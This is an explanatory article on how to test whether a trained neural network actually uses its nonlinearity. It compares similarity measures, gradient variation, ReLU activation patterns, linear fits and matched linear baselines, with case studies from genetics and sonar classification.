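In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain part of this contrast mathematically. They studied data with two properties, such as shape and colour, and asked whether the difference between a square and a circle has the same direction in hidden space for red objects as for blue ones. With erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh, very wide networks give a result close to that of linear networks. With ReLU, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. If the targets encode the properties perfectly, a linear network always ends with parallel directions, but a ReLU network does so only if the inputs are not arranged too unfavourably.

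### When different groups produce a different boundary

Different hidden units sometimes indicate a different solution. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks on four points that form an XOR pattern in two inputs. A third input is Δ for the positive points and -Δ for the negative ones, so the data are linearly separable whenever Δ is above zero.

The hidden units can form two groups, one for each class, or four groups, one for each point. With small starting weights, a group learns at a speed proportional to the length of the sum of yx over the points that activate it. If the XOR inputs are 1 and -1, two points of the same class cancel in those inputs and leave a length of 2Δ. A single point gives √(2 + Δ²). The two speeds are equal when

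4Δ² = 2 + Δ²,

which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Above this value, the two groups learn faster and the network learns a linear boundary. Below it, the four groups learn faster and the boundary is nonlinear, although a flat one would still work.

Jarvis and colleagues found that a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever arrangement was faster. In this task, the number of groups is good evidence about the boundary because the theory connects the two. Without that connection, it would be weak evidence, since units can split into groups while the output remains linear.

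### Only used units have to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, identify conditions under which two networks must share individual hidden units. They call a ReLU unit used if its sum before the ReLU is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and it has a nonzero outgoing weight. The formal version also requires that no other such unit bends at exactly the same set of inputs.

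Their theorem assumes that a linear map (with added constants) turns the hidden sums of network A into those of network B without losing information, and that another such map does the same in the next layer. Every used unit in A must then have a partner in B whose sum is a multiple of the sum of the unit in A.

The proof uses the fact that the next layer's response changes slope when the sum of a used unit crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove this change, so network B's next layer must change slope at the same inputs. Only a ReLU unit in B whose sum is zero at those inputs can cause this. Two linear functions that are zero on the same flat set are multiples of each other, so the two units match up to scale.

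For example, suppose A has the hidden units ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2). If B used ReLU(z1 + z2) and ReLU(z1 - z2) instead, its bends would lie along the diagonals, and no output weights could move them back to the axes. But if z1 and z2 always lie between 0 and 5, the inputs never cross the bend of either unit in A. B can then use ReLU(z1 + z2) and ReLU(z1 - z2 + 5). Neither sum is ever negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the output layer can recover z1 and z2 by adding, subtracting and correcting for the constant. Units whose bends are never crossed can therefore be recombined in the same way as linear units.

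Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used units that can solve it. Dividing this number by the layer's width gives the minimum share of units that must match. If a linear function solves the task and the inputs are bounded, biases can keep every unit's sum positive. The minimum is then zero, so linear separability alone does not force any hidden units to match. If training produces used units anyway, the theorem applies to them.

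The definition also handles ReLU networks that learn a linear function from symmetric data. Each unit has an outgoing weight and a pre-activation that crosses zero, but the units all bend at the same inputs and their bends cancel. Merging them leaves no used nonlinearity, even though each unit outputs zero for half of the inputs.

The definition is harder to apply to an experiment. A finite set of samples has gaps, so strictly speaking it can't move a unit's input continuously across the bend, and the experimenter has to choose a continuous range of inputs. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, is curved everywhere, so any softplus unit whose input varies may count as used, however slight the curvature. Similarly, a tanh unit with sums between -0.1 and 0.1 is nonlinear, but rotating a layer of such units would hardly affect what the network can compute, so for these functions the amount of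 curvature matters more than whether there is any.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, a linear match at the last layer forces units to match in earlier layers too, apart from exceptional weights. Theiss and colleagues object to the broader idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, because spare units let many different hidden layers solve a task, however hard it is. Yamins and Nayebi reply that large networks may use most of their units, since making them larger keeps improving their performance. The objection seems stronger for the separable circles, because three linear units could have replaced all 200.

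### What a fair comparison needs

Hidden units can differ even between two networks of the same kind. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) shows two networks trained on the same task, both with an accuracy of about 0.99, whose hidden units have clearly different boundary lines. An experimenter who trained only one linear and one nonlinear network could easily attribute such a difference to the activation function.

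The comparison needs several networks of each kind, trained from different random starting weights. Comparing the linear networks with one another first shows how much the similarity scores vary without any nonlinearity. If the scores between linear and nonlinear networks fall in the same range, the measure has found no difference. If they are lower, even though networks of the same kind have high scores with one another, the activation function probably matters. Starting weights, optimiser and training error should be as similar as possible between the two kinds, because each can change the hidden layer.

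Feng and colleagues' 16 copies of each circle network would allow 120 comparisons between linear networks and 256 between linear and tanh networks. But averaging the copies' pictures hides how much they differ. The 256 comparisons would also not be independent, because each network appears in many of them, so a significance test should randomly reassign whole networks rather than single pairs.

A similarity score can reflect the architecture more than what the network has learned, so untrained networks are a further control. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, with 30 random starts per configuration. The hidden responses of these networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves, clustered by activation function (tanh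 or ReLU), although the stable states and the routes between them were often much the same. Some trained and untrained networks of one type were more alike than trained networks of different types.

The measure itself also decides which differences count:

| Measure | Changes if we rotate a hidden layer? | Changes under other invertible maps? |
|---|---|---|
| Population count | Yes | Yes |
| Matching of single units | Yes | Yes |
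| Correlation of similarity matrices | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes |
| Regression of one layer on another | No | Only if we transform the layer being predicted |
| Canonical correlation | No | No |

Canonical correlation finds the weighted sums of units that correlate most strongly between two layers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unchanged by any invertible linear map of a layer's units can't distinguish layers with at least as many units as samples, if each layer's responses to the samples are linearly independent. Such a measure would be useless with 200 hidden units and three images.

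Measures that ignore rotations suit linear networks, where a rotation doesn't change what the network can compute. In a ReLU network, a rotation changes where the function bends, so these measures discard information about the nonlinearity. It is therefore worth using one measure that ignores rotations and one that doesn't, with the linear networks as a baseline for both.

Scores can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA between unrelated layers grows with the ratio of units to samples. It would be about 0.5 for two layers of 600 independent Gaussian units and 600 images. They recommend shuffling the samples in one layer many times and recording how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. If an experimenter reports only the best match among many pairs of layers, each shuffle must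 also take the best match among those pairs.

Shuffling doesn't help with the circle experiment, because three images have only six possible orders, so even a perfect match would have a one in six chance of arising from a random order. With any number of images, shuffling only tests whether two hidden layers are related at all. The hidden layers of two networks trained on the same images almost always are, so the comparison between linear networks is still necessary.

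## Which tests show that a trained network uses its nonlinearity?

The input gradient gives the most direct test. If it differs between two inputs, the network computes a nonlinear function. The on-off patterns of ReLU units and the share of saturated tanh units describe only the hidden layer, whose nonlinearities can cancel in the output. The error of the best linear fit measures how much the nonlinearity affects the outputs on a given set of inputs. Comparing the network with a matched linear one tests whether the nonlinearity improves accuracy, but the linear network may do worse only because its training went badly.

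### How much the input gradient varies

To run this test, an experimenter calculates the gradient at many inputs and divides the standard deviation of these gradients by the size of their average. The result is the coefficient of variation, which is zero for a linear network. The unbalanced pair of leaky ReLU units described earlier has a slope of 1.2 on one side of its boundary and 2.1 on the other. If half of the inputs lie on each side, the average slope is 1.65, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the coefficient is 0.27.

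The comparison must use the whole gradient, not just its length. On orthogonally separable data, a ReLU network can have the gradient (1, 0) at every positive sample and (0, 1) at every negative one. Both gradients have length 1, so the coefficient of variation of their lengths is 0, but that of the vectors is 1 if the classes are equally large.

The coefficient can be large even when the nonlinearity barely affects the output. The function x + 0.01 sin(100x) has slopes between 0 and 2 and a coefficient of about 0.7, but it never differs from x by more than 0.01. The coefficient also becomes arbitrarily large as the average gradient approaches zero.

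The opposite error arises when the function bends only between samples. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by measuring how far the output departs from a steady change between its two end values as the input moves in a straight line from one sample to another. The earlier example, x + ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1), has a slope of 1 at both x = -1 and x = 2. Its output goes from -1 to 3 between these points, but it is 1/3 below the straight line joining those two values at x = 0 and 1/3 above it at x = 1. The total area between the output and this line, which the paper calls the absolute deviation, is 0.5. Doubling the outputs doubles this area, so it is best to divide it by the range of the outputs before comparing networks.

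### Counting on-off patterns

Each input to a ReLU network switches some hidden units on and leaves the others off. All inputs with the same on-off pattern form a region, within which the network is linear apart from an added constant. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that these regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. So if all samples have the same pattern, the network is also linear everywhere between them, which equal gradients at the samples would not guarantee.

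Finding many activation patterns doesn't show that a network uses its nonlinearity, because the network can still compute a linear function. For example, the pair ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) always outputs z. As z rises through zero, one unit switches on and the other switches off, but the slope of the output stays at 1. Fifty such pairs whose units switch along different lines through the origin of a plane would produce 100 patterns, and the gradient would still be constant.

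The number of linear regions in a network depends on the definition used. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature. Two depend on which units are on, and four depend only on the function the network computes. The pair above has three regions under one of the first two definitions, because the point z = 0, where both units are off, counts as a separate region. It has two regions under the other, which ignores such thin sets, and one under each of the remaining four.

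For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give an exact test for linearity. First, group the units that switch at the same inputs. Within a group, every unit's sum is a multiple c of one common sum g. As g passes through zero, a unit with output weight a changes the output's slope by a|c| times the slope of g. The changes cancel if

Σ a|c| = 0,

where the sum runs over the units in the group. The network is linear, apart from a constant, exactly when this holds for every group. For ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z), the sum is 1 - 1 = 0, while for ReLU(z) + ReLU(-z), which equals |z|, it is 2.

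A computer can run this test quickly even on a wide network. After ordinary training, though, units rarely switch at exactly the same inputs, so an experimenter would have to group units that switch at nearly the same inputs and report how large a change of slope remains. For two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network is linear is NP-hard, so no fast method can give the right answer for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

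The number of patterns also depends heavily on the network's size. Hanin and Rolnick trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. Before training, the count was about half the square of the number of hidden units, or roughly 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20, and it changed little during training. They prove that, for typical weights, most regions have different gradients. Exact cancellation is therefore unusual unless something in the data or training produces it.

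Gradients can differ between regions and still be nearly the same. Gamba and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the labels replaced by noise. Wider networks had more regions along the lines between samples. Their absolute deviation from a straight line first rose with width and then fell, so the widest networks had more regions than those of intermediate width but were closer to linear along these lines.

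### A nonlinear network with almost linear features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used both tests on a network whose features look linear. They generated each input from two source variables, each between -1 and 1. The network received 256 cosines of random weighted sums of these variables, not the variables themselves. It passed the cosines through 1,024 ReLU units to produce 1,024 features. A final linear layer then had to recover the two variables from these features. Training included strong weight decay, which keeps weights small.

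As a control, the researchers forced all the hidden sums to be positive, so that ReLU changed nothing and the network became affine (linear apart from a constant). The figures for the trained network are averages over five networks, each tested on 2,000 new points:

| | Trained network | Network forced to be affine |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct on-off patterns | 1,988 | 1 |
| Average share of units switched on | 27% | 100% |
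| Coefficient of variation of the gradient | 0.66 | 0.0000000000000024 |

The tiny coefficient in the control comes from rounding errors, so the tests correctly show that the control is affine. The trained network's pattern count is close to its maximum of 2,000, one pattern per point, so we could hardly use the count to tell this network from a much more strongly curved one. The variation in the gradient shows that the trained network is nonlinear.

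Yet a linear function of the two source variables explained 99.4% of the variance in the network's features. Both results can hold because the gradient describes the network's response to the cosines, while the 99.4% describes the features' relation to the source variables. The cosines are strongly curved functions of those variables, and a linear function of the variables explains only 24.5% of the cosines' variance. The network's nonlinearity largely undoes this curvature.

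The same thing can happen with a single source variable z. Suppose the input x equals z when z is negative and 2z when z is positive. The network

ReLU(x)/2 - ReLU(-x)

then returns z exactly. Its slope with respect to x is 1 for negative inputs and 1/2 for positive ones, but its slope with respect to z is always 1. A claim that a network is linear therefore needs to name the variables in which it is linear.

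The nearly linear features alone are not evidence of nonlinear processing, because Kutluozen and colleagues constructed an affine map of the cosines whose outputs reach 89.9% on the same measure. The task probably did not require nonlinearity either. According to their theory, a weighted sum of enough random features can recover such variables, and 256 cosines should be plenty for two variables. If so, a matched linear network would perform about as well as the trained ReLU network, even though the ReLU network was clearly nonlinear in the cosines.

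Without weight decay, the source variables explained only 78% of the features' variance, but the final layer recovered those variables as accurately as it did with weight decay.

### Saturated tanh units

Tanh units have no on-off patterns, so researchers measure saturation instead. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) counts the outputs close to -1 or 1, but the result depends on the cutoff chosen. Chiefa and colleagues avoid a cutoff by averaging the squared tanh outputs over a layer. This average equals one minus the average slope of the units. A unit's squared output is 0.21 if its input sum is 0.5, 0.58 if it is 1, and 0.99 if it is 3.

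They calculated this average separately for each input to their proton model. With large starting weights, saturation was strongest for constituents with a small share of the momentum, because the network also receives the logarithm of that share, which has a large magnitude when the share is small. A single average over all inputs would have hidden this difference.

A saturated unit whose output is close to 1 for every sample only adds a constant, so it doesn't make the network nonlinear on the data. The arrangement that brings all nine outputs of the circle network to 100 contains fifty such units.

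A unit far from saturation can approximate a linear one. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses a result by Kidger and Lyons, who showed that a single unit with a smooth activation function can copy its input as accurately as we like over any limited range. This is done by shrinking the input and enlarging the output by the same factor. For example, tanh(0.01x)/0.01 is 4.996 when x is 5.

But large output weights can also magnify the little curvature that remains. Consider the pair

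tanh(0.1(x - 1.5)) - tanh(0.1(x - 2.5)),

which responds slightly more to the middle circle image than to the other two. The average squared tanh output over the three images is only 0.009, so the units look almost perfectly linear. With output weights of 2,000 and -2,000, the middle image still gets an output about 2 higher than the others. An added constant could then give it the opposite sign.

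A better check is to calculate each output with and without tanh, using the same weights. The difference reflects the output weights and shows how far the network departs from its weight-product map at each sample. Even if the difference is large, the network may still be close to another linear function, such as one with half the slope.

### The best linear fit to the outputs

An experimenter can easily find the linear function closest to a network by collecting the network's outputs for many inputs and fitting a linear function with an added constant by least squares. The experimenter then calculates the share of the outputs' variance that the fit leaves unexplained. If z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, this share is 27% for ReLU(z), 100% for |z|, and 36% for a step from -1 to 1 at zero, which is what a fully saturated tanh unit computes.

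These figures depend on the inputs. If z is always either -2 or 2, a straight line fits the step perfectly. Linearly separable classes that form two tight clusters come close to this case, so a strongly saturated network can look linear on all its samples. Inputs between the clusters would reveal the step.

The fit also becomes meaningless when there are few samples. A linear function of 10,000 pixels can match any outputs for the three separate circle images. The experimenter should therefore fit the linear function on one set of inputs and measure its error on another.

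*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) tracks this error while a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns to classify handwritten digits. The unexplained share fell during the first few hundred steps, began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. Over that period, a quadratic function, which also contains squares and products of the inputs, fitted the network about as well as before, so the network seems to have added mostly quadratic structure. The fits assume that the inputs come from Gaussian clouds with the same averages and covariances as the ten digit classes, so they describe the network's behaviour on those clouds and only indirectly on real digits.

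A low average error can hide rare inputs on which the nonlinearity is essential. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) studied language models, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer. Balogh replaced these networks, one at a time, with their best linear fits and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next piece of text.

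In GPT-2 Medium, the increase in perplexity ranged from 1.6% in a middle layer to 12.3% in the last. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the small network in the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. Within a layer, the replacement made almost no difference at most positions in the text, and a few positions accounted for most of the need for nonlinearity. The same word could need it in one context and not in another. Experimenters should therefore look at the whole distribution of errors and at the effect on the final predictions.

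Balogh also argues that some of the nonlinear parts were harmful, because perplexity fell by 10.2% after four of them were made linear and the model was trained further. But the same kind of further training lowered the unmodified model's perplexity by 14.8%, so the 10.2% fall isn't evidence that removing the nonlinearity helped. A version that chose between the linear and nonlinear parts at each position did beat this control, lowering perplexity by 17.3%.

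Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, apply a related idea to individual activation functions. Their affinity score is 1 if a function is linear on the inputs it receives and lower if it is not, so a ReLU whose inputs are all positive scores 1. But the score is computed for each activation function, not for the network's output. If z takes both signs, both units in ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z) would therefore count as nonlinear, even though the output is z.

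The affinity score can also rate a nonlinear function as perfectly linear if the function both falls and rises. The score compares the distribution of the function's outputs with that of a linear function's outputs, not the two outputs for each input. If z is spread evenly between -1 and 1, then |z| and (z + 1)/2 are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The affinity score of |z| is therefore a perfect 1, although the best linear fit explains none of its variance. ReLU and tanh never fall, so they do not cause this problem.

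### Training a matched linear network

A network's nonlinearity may not make it more accurate. To test whether it does, an experimenter can train a matched linear network from scratch and compare the accuracy of the two on new data. Removing the activation function from a trained network is a less fair test, because its weights were trained with that function in place.

Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024) compared linear and nonlinear hidden units in *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, using tasks for which they had worked out the best strategy. Their networks received signals for "left" or "right" through two channels, comparable to sight and hearing, and had to report the correct direction. In one task, the best strategy was to add up all the evidence, and linear hidden units were sufficient. In another, each channel alone contained as many signals for the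 left as for the right, and only the moments when both channels agreed indicated the correct direction. Linear units were not sufficient for this task, but ReLU and two other nonlinear functions all worked equally well.

However, similar accuracy does not show that a linear rule is the best one. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the best linear and nonlinear rules in 2,836 versions of a task in which a predator detects prey. The nonlinear rule can never be worse, but its median advantage was only 0.73 percentage points, and its largest was 13.7. An experimenter with a small test set would usually miss the difference.

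### Nonlinearity in polygenic scores

In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the matched-network test to polygenic scores, using data from 125,000 participants of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health study. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait, usually by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. This sum is linear, so a nonlinear network should do better if variants change one another's effects.

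They examined 28 traits, 21 of them cancers. For each trait, they trained networks with three hidden layers on 60% of the participants, used another 20% to choose between a larger and a smaller network, and tested the chosen one on the rest. They trained matched linear networks in the same way. They measured performance by r², the squared correlation between predicted and actual values.

| Inputs | Median gain from nonlinearity | Nonlinear network's r² compared with linear regression |
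|---|---|---|
| Genetic variants | 6.86% | 93.2% |
| Variants and environmental factors | 3.77% | 94.88% |

The nonlinear networks did better than the linear networks but worse than much simpler linear formulas. Kelemen and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes, or between genes and environment, contribute only a little.

They also ran the comparison on simulated traits, for which they knew whether the variants interacted:

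| Simulated trait | Inputs weighted in advance? | Gain from nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Effects only add up | No | 3.7% |
| Effects only add up, some relevant variants missing | No | 1.6% |
| Effects only add up, some relevant variants missing | Yes | 0.2% |
| One third interactions | Yes | 2.8% |
| Two thirds interactions | Yes | 9.4% |
| Only interactions among four variants | Yes | 9.5% |
| Only interactions among four variants | No | 10.9% |

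The first row shows that nonlinear networks can do better even when there is no nonlinearity to find. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so one variant carries information about the others. Two variants combined may even reveal a third that is missing from the data. A nonlinear network can use these patterns, and its improvement then looks like the effect of an interaction. To reduce this problem, the researchers multiplied each variant by its coefficient in an existing polygenic score, which already accounts for shared inheritance. They did the same for the real traits, so shared inheritance probably does not explain all of the 6.86% gain.

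Interactions may not explain the gap either. In the simulations, a gain of 6.86% corresponds to a trait about half due to interactions, which hardly fits the conclusion that interactions contribute little. Differences in training could account for part of the gap. Because the inputs were already multiplied by the coefficients of the existing score, a linear network could come close to that score by adding them up. Yet most of the linear networks did worse than the nonlinear ones, which also fell short of the score. Training evidently moved the linear networks away from a good solution that they could easily represent.

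The results for single traits support the same conclusion. The nonlinear network was 35% better than the linear one for venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins) but 14.6% worse for fasting glucose. Since the nonlinear units can approximate linear ones as closely as we like, the worse result for glucose must come from training, overfitting or chance. Some of the gains could have the same causes. Training the networks repeatedly from different starting weights could show whether they do.

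### Sonar echoes from rocks and mines

Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained networks to distinguish the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, from those of a rock, then analysed the hidden units to find out how the networks did it. They used 208 echoes, each described by 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. The dataset's description, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, lists the accuracy of networks with up to 24 hidden units. In one series of experiments, the researchers split the echoes at random. In the other, they balanced the training and test sets, of 104 echoes each, so that both would cover all the angles from which the sonar had hit the objects.

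| Hidden units | Random splits: training | Random splits: test | Balanced halves: training | Balanced halves: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 77.1% | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 81.9% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 84.5% | 100.0% | 89.2% |

Ten years after the results in the table, Torres-Moreno and Gordon found that a single flat boundary, the only kind a network without hidden units can draw, separates all 208 echoes without error. *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task* (Torres-Moreno and Gordon, 2009) gives the weights for this boundary and for two others, one that separates only the training half and one that separates only the test half. The network without hidden units therefore stopped at 79.3% because of its training, not because the task requires nonlinearity.

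Training the linear classifier better also narrows the gap on new echoes. The boundary that Torres-Moreno and Gordon fitted to the training half misclassified 20 of the 104 echoes in the test half, an accuracy of 80.8%. Gorman and Sejnowski's best network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than their own linear network, but only 9.6 points, or ten echoes, more accurate than this boundary. When Torres-Moreno and Gordon swapped the two halves, the linear classifier misclassified 24 echoes.

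Cover's formula gives the probability that a flat boundary can separate randomly labelled points. With 60 inputs and a constant, that probability is 96% for 104 points, so the separability of the training half is almost no evidence that the labels are related to a flat boundary. For all 208 points, the probability is about seven in ten billion, so the labels must have some real relation to one.

Separability does not determine whether a linear or a nonlinear network predicts new echoes better. Some linear boundary classifies all 208 echoes correctly, but a network trained on 104 of them cannot identify it from those alone. If the 104 labels were random, separating boundaries would disagree on the class of a new point about 98% of the time. Real labels restrict the boundary more, but the published weight vectors for the two halves of the data are still about 60 degrees apart.

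The boundary for the full set also passes extremely close to some of the echoes. The echoes that one of the other two boundaries gets wrong lie between about 0.00004 and 0.04 from the full-set boundary. A little noise in the measurements would push the closest ones across. If a curved boundary follows the real difference between rocks and cylinders more closely, it can classify new echoes better, even though a flat one fits all the existing ones.

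Hidden units can also make predictions worse. In earlier work with their own training method, Torres-Moreno and Gordon needed two hidden units to fit the training half of the sonar data without error, but a single unit was more accurate on the test half. Whether hidden units help on this data thus depends on the training method.

We also can't tell from the accuracies whether the hidden units that Gorman and Sejnowski analysed were working nonlinearly. Measuring the input gradients of their networks would show whether they were. To find out whether nonlinearity improves predictions, we would need to train networks with 12 linear hidden units until they fit the training echoes as well as the nonlinear networks do, then compare the two kinds on many different balanced splits.

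### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can settle the matter early and to leave the training of new networks until last.

1. Choose the variables in which the network might be linear and the range of inputs that matters. Include inputs between the samples, especially if the classes form tight clusters.
2. Look for a quick proof of linearity. If all the chosen inputs give the same on-off pattern, a ReLU network is linear on them. With one hidden layer, it is also linear if the changes of slope cancel in every group of units. A tanh network is nearly linear if removing tanh hardly changes its outputs.
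3. If none of these applies, compare the gradients as vectors and measure the deviation along lines between samples. Run the same code on a network forced to be affine, which should give zero apart from rounding errors, and on the network as it was before training, which shows how much of the variation was there from the start.
4. If the gradients vary, fit a linear function to the outputs and test it on other inputs. Record how many predicted classes change when it replaces the network, and examine the inputs with the largest errors.
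5. Train several matched linear networks and several new copies of the nonlinear one, all from different starting weights. Check first that the linear networks fit the training data as well as a good linear classifier does. Then compare the two groups on new data, using several splits if the data set is small.
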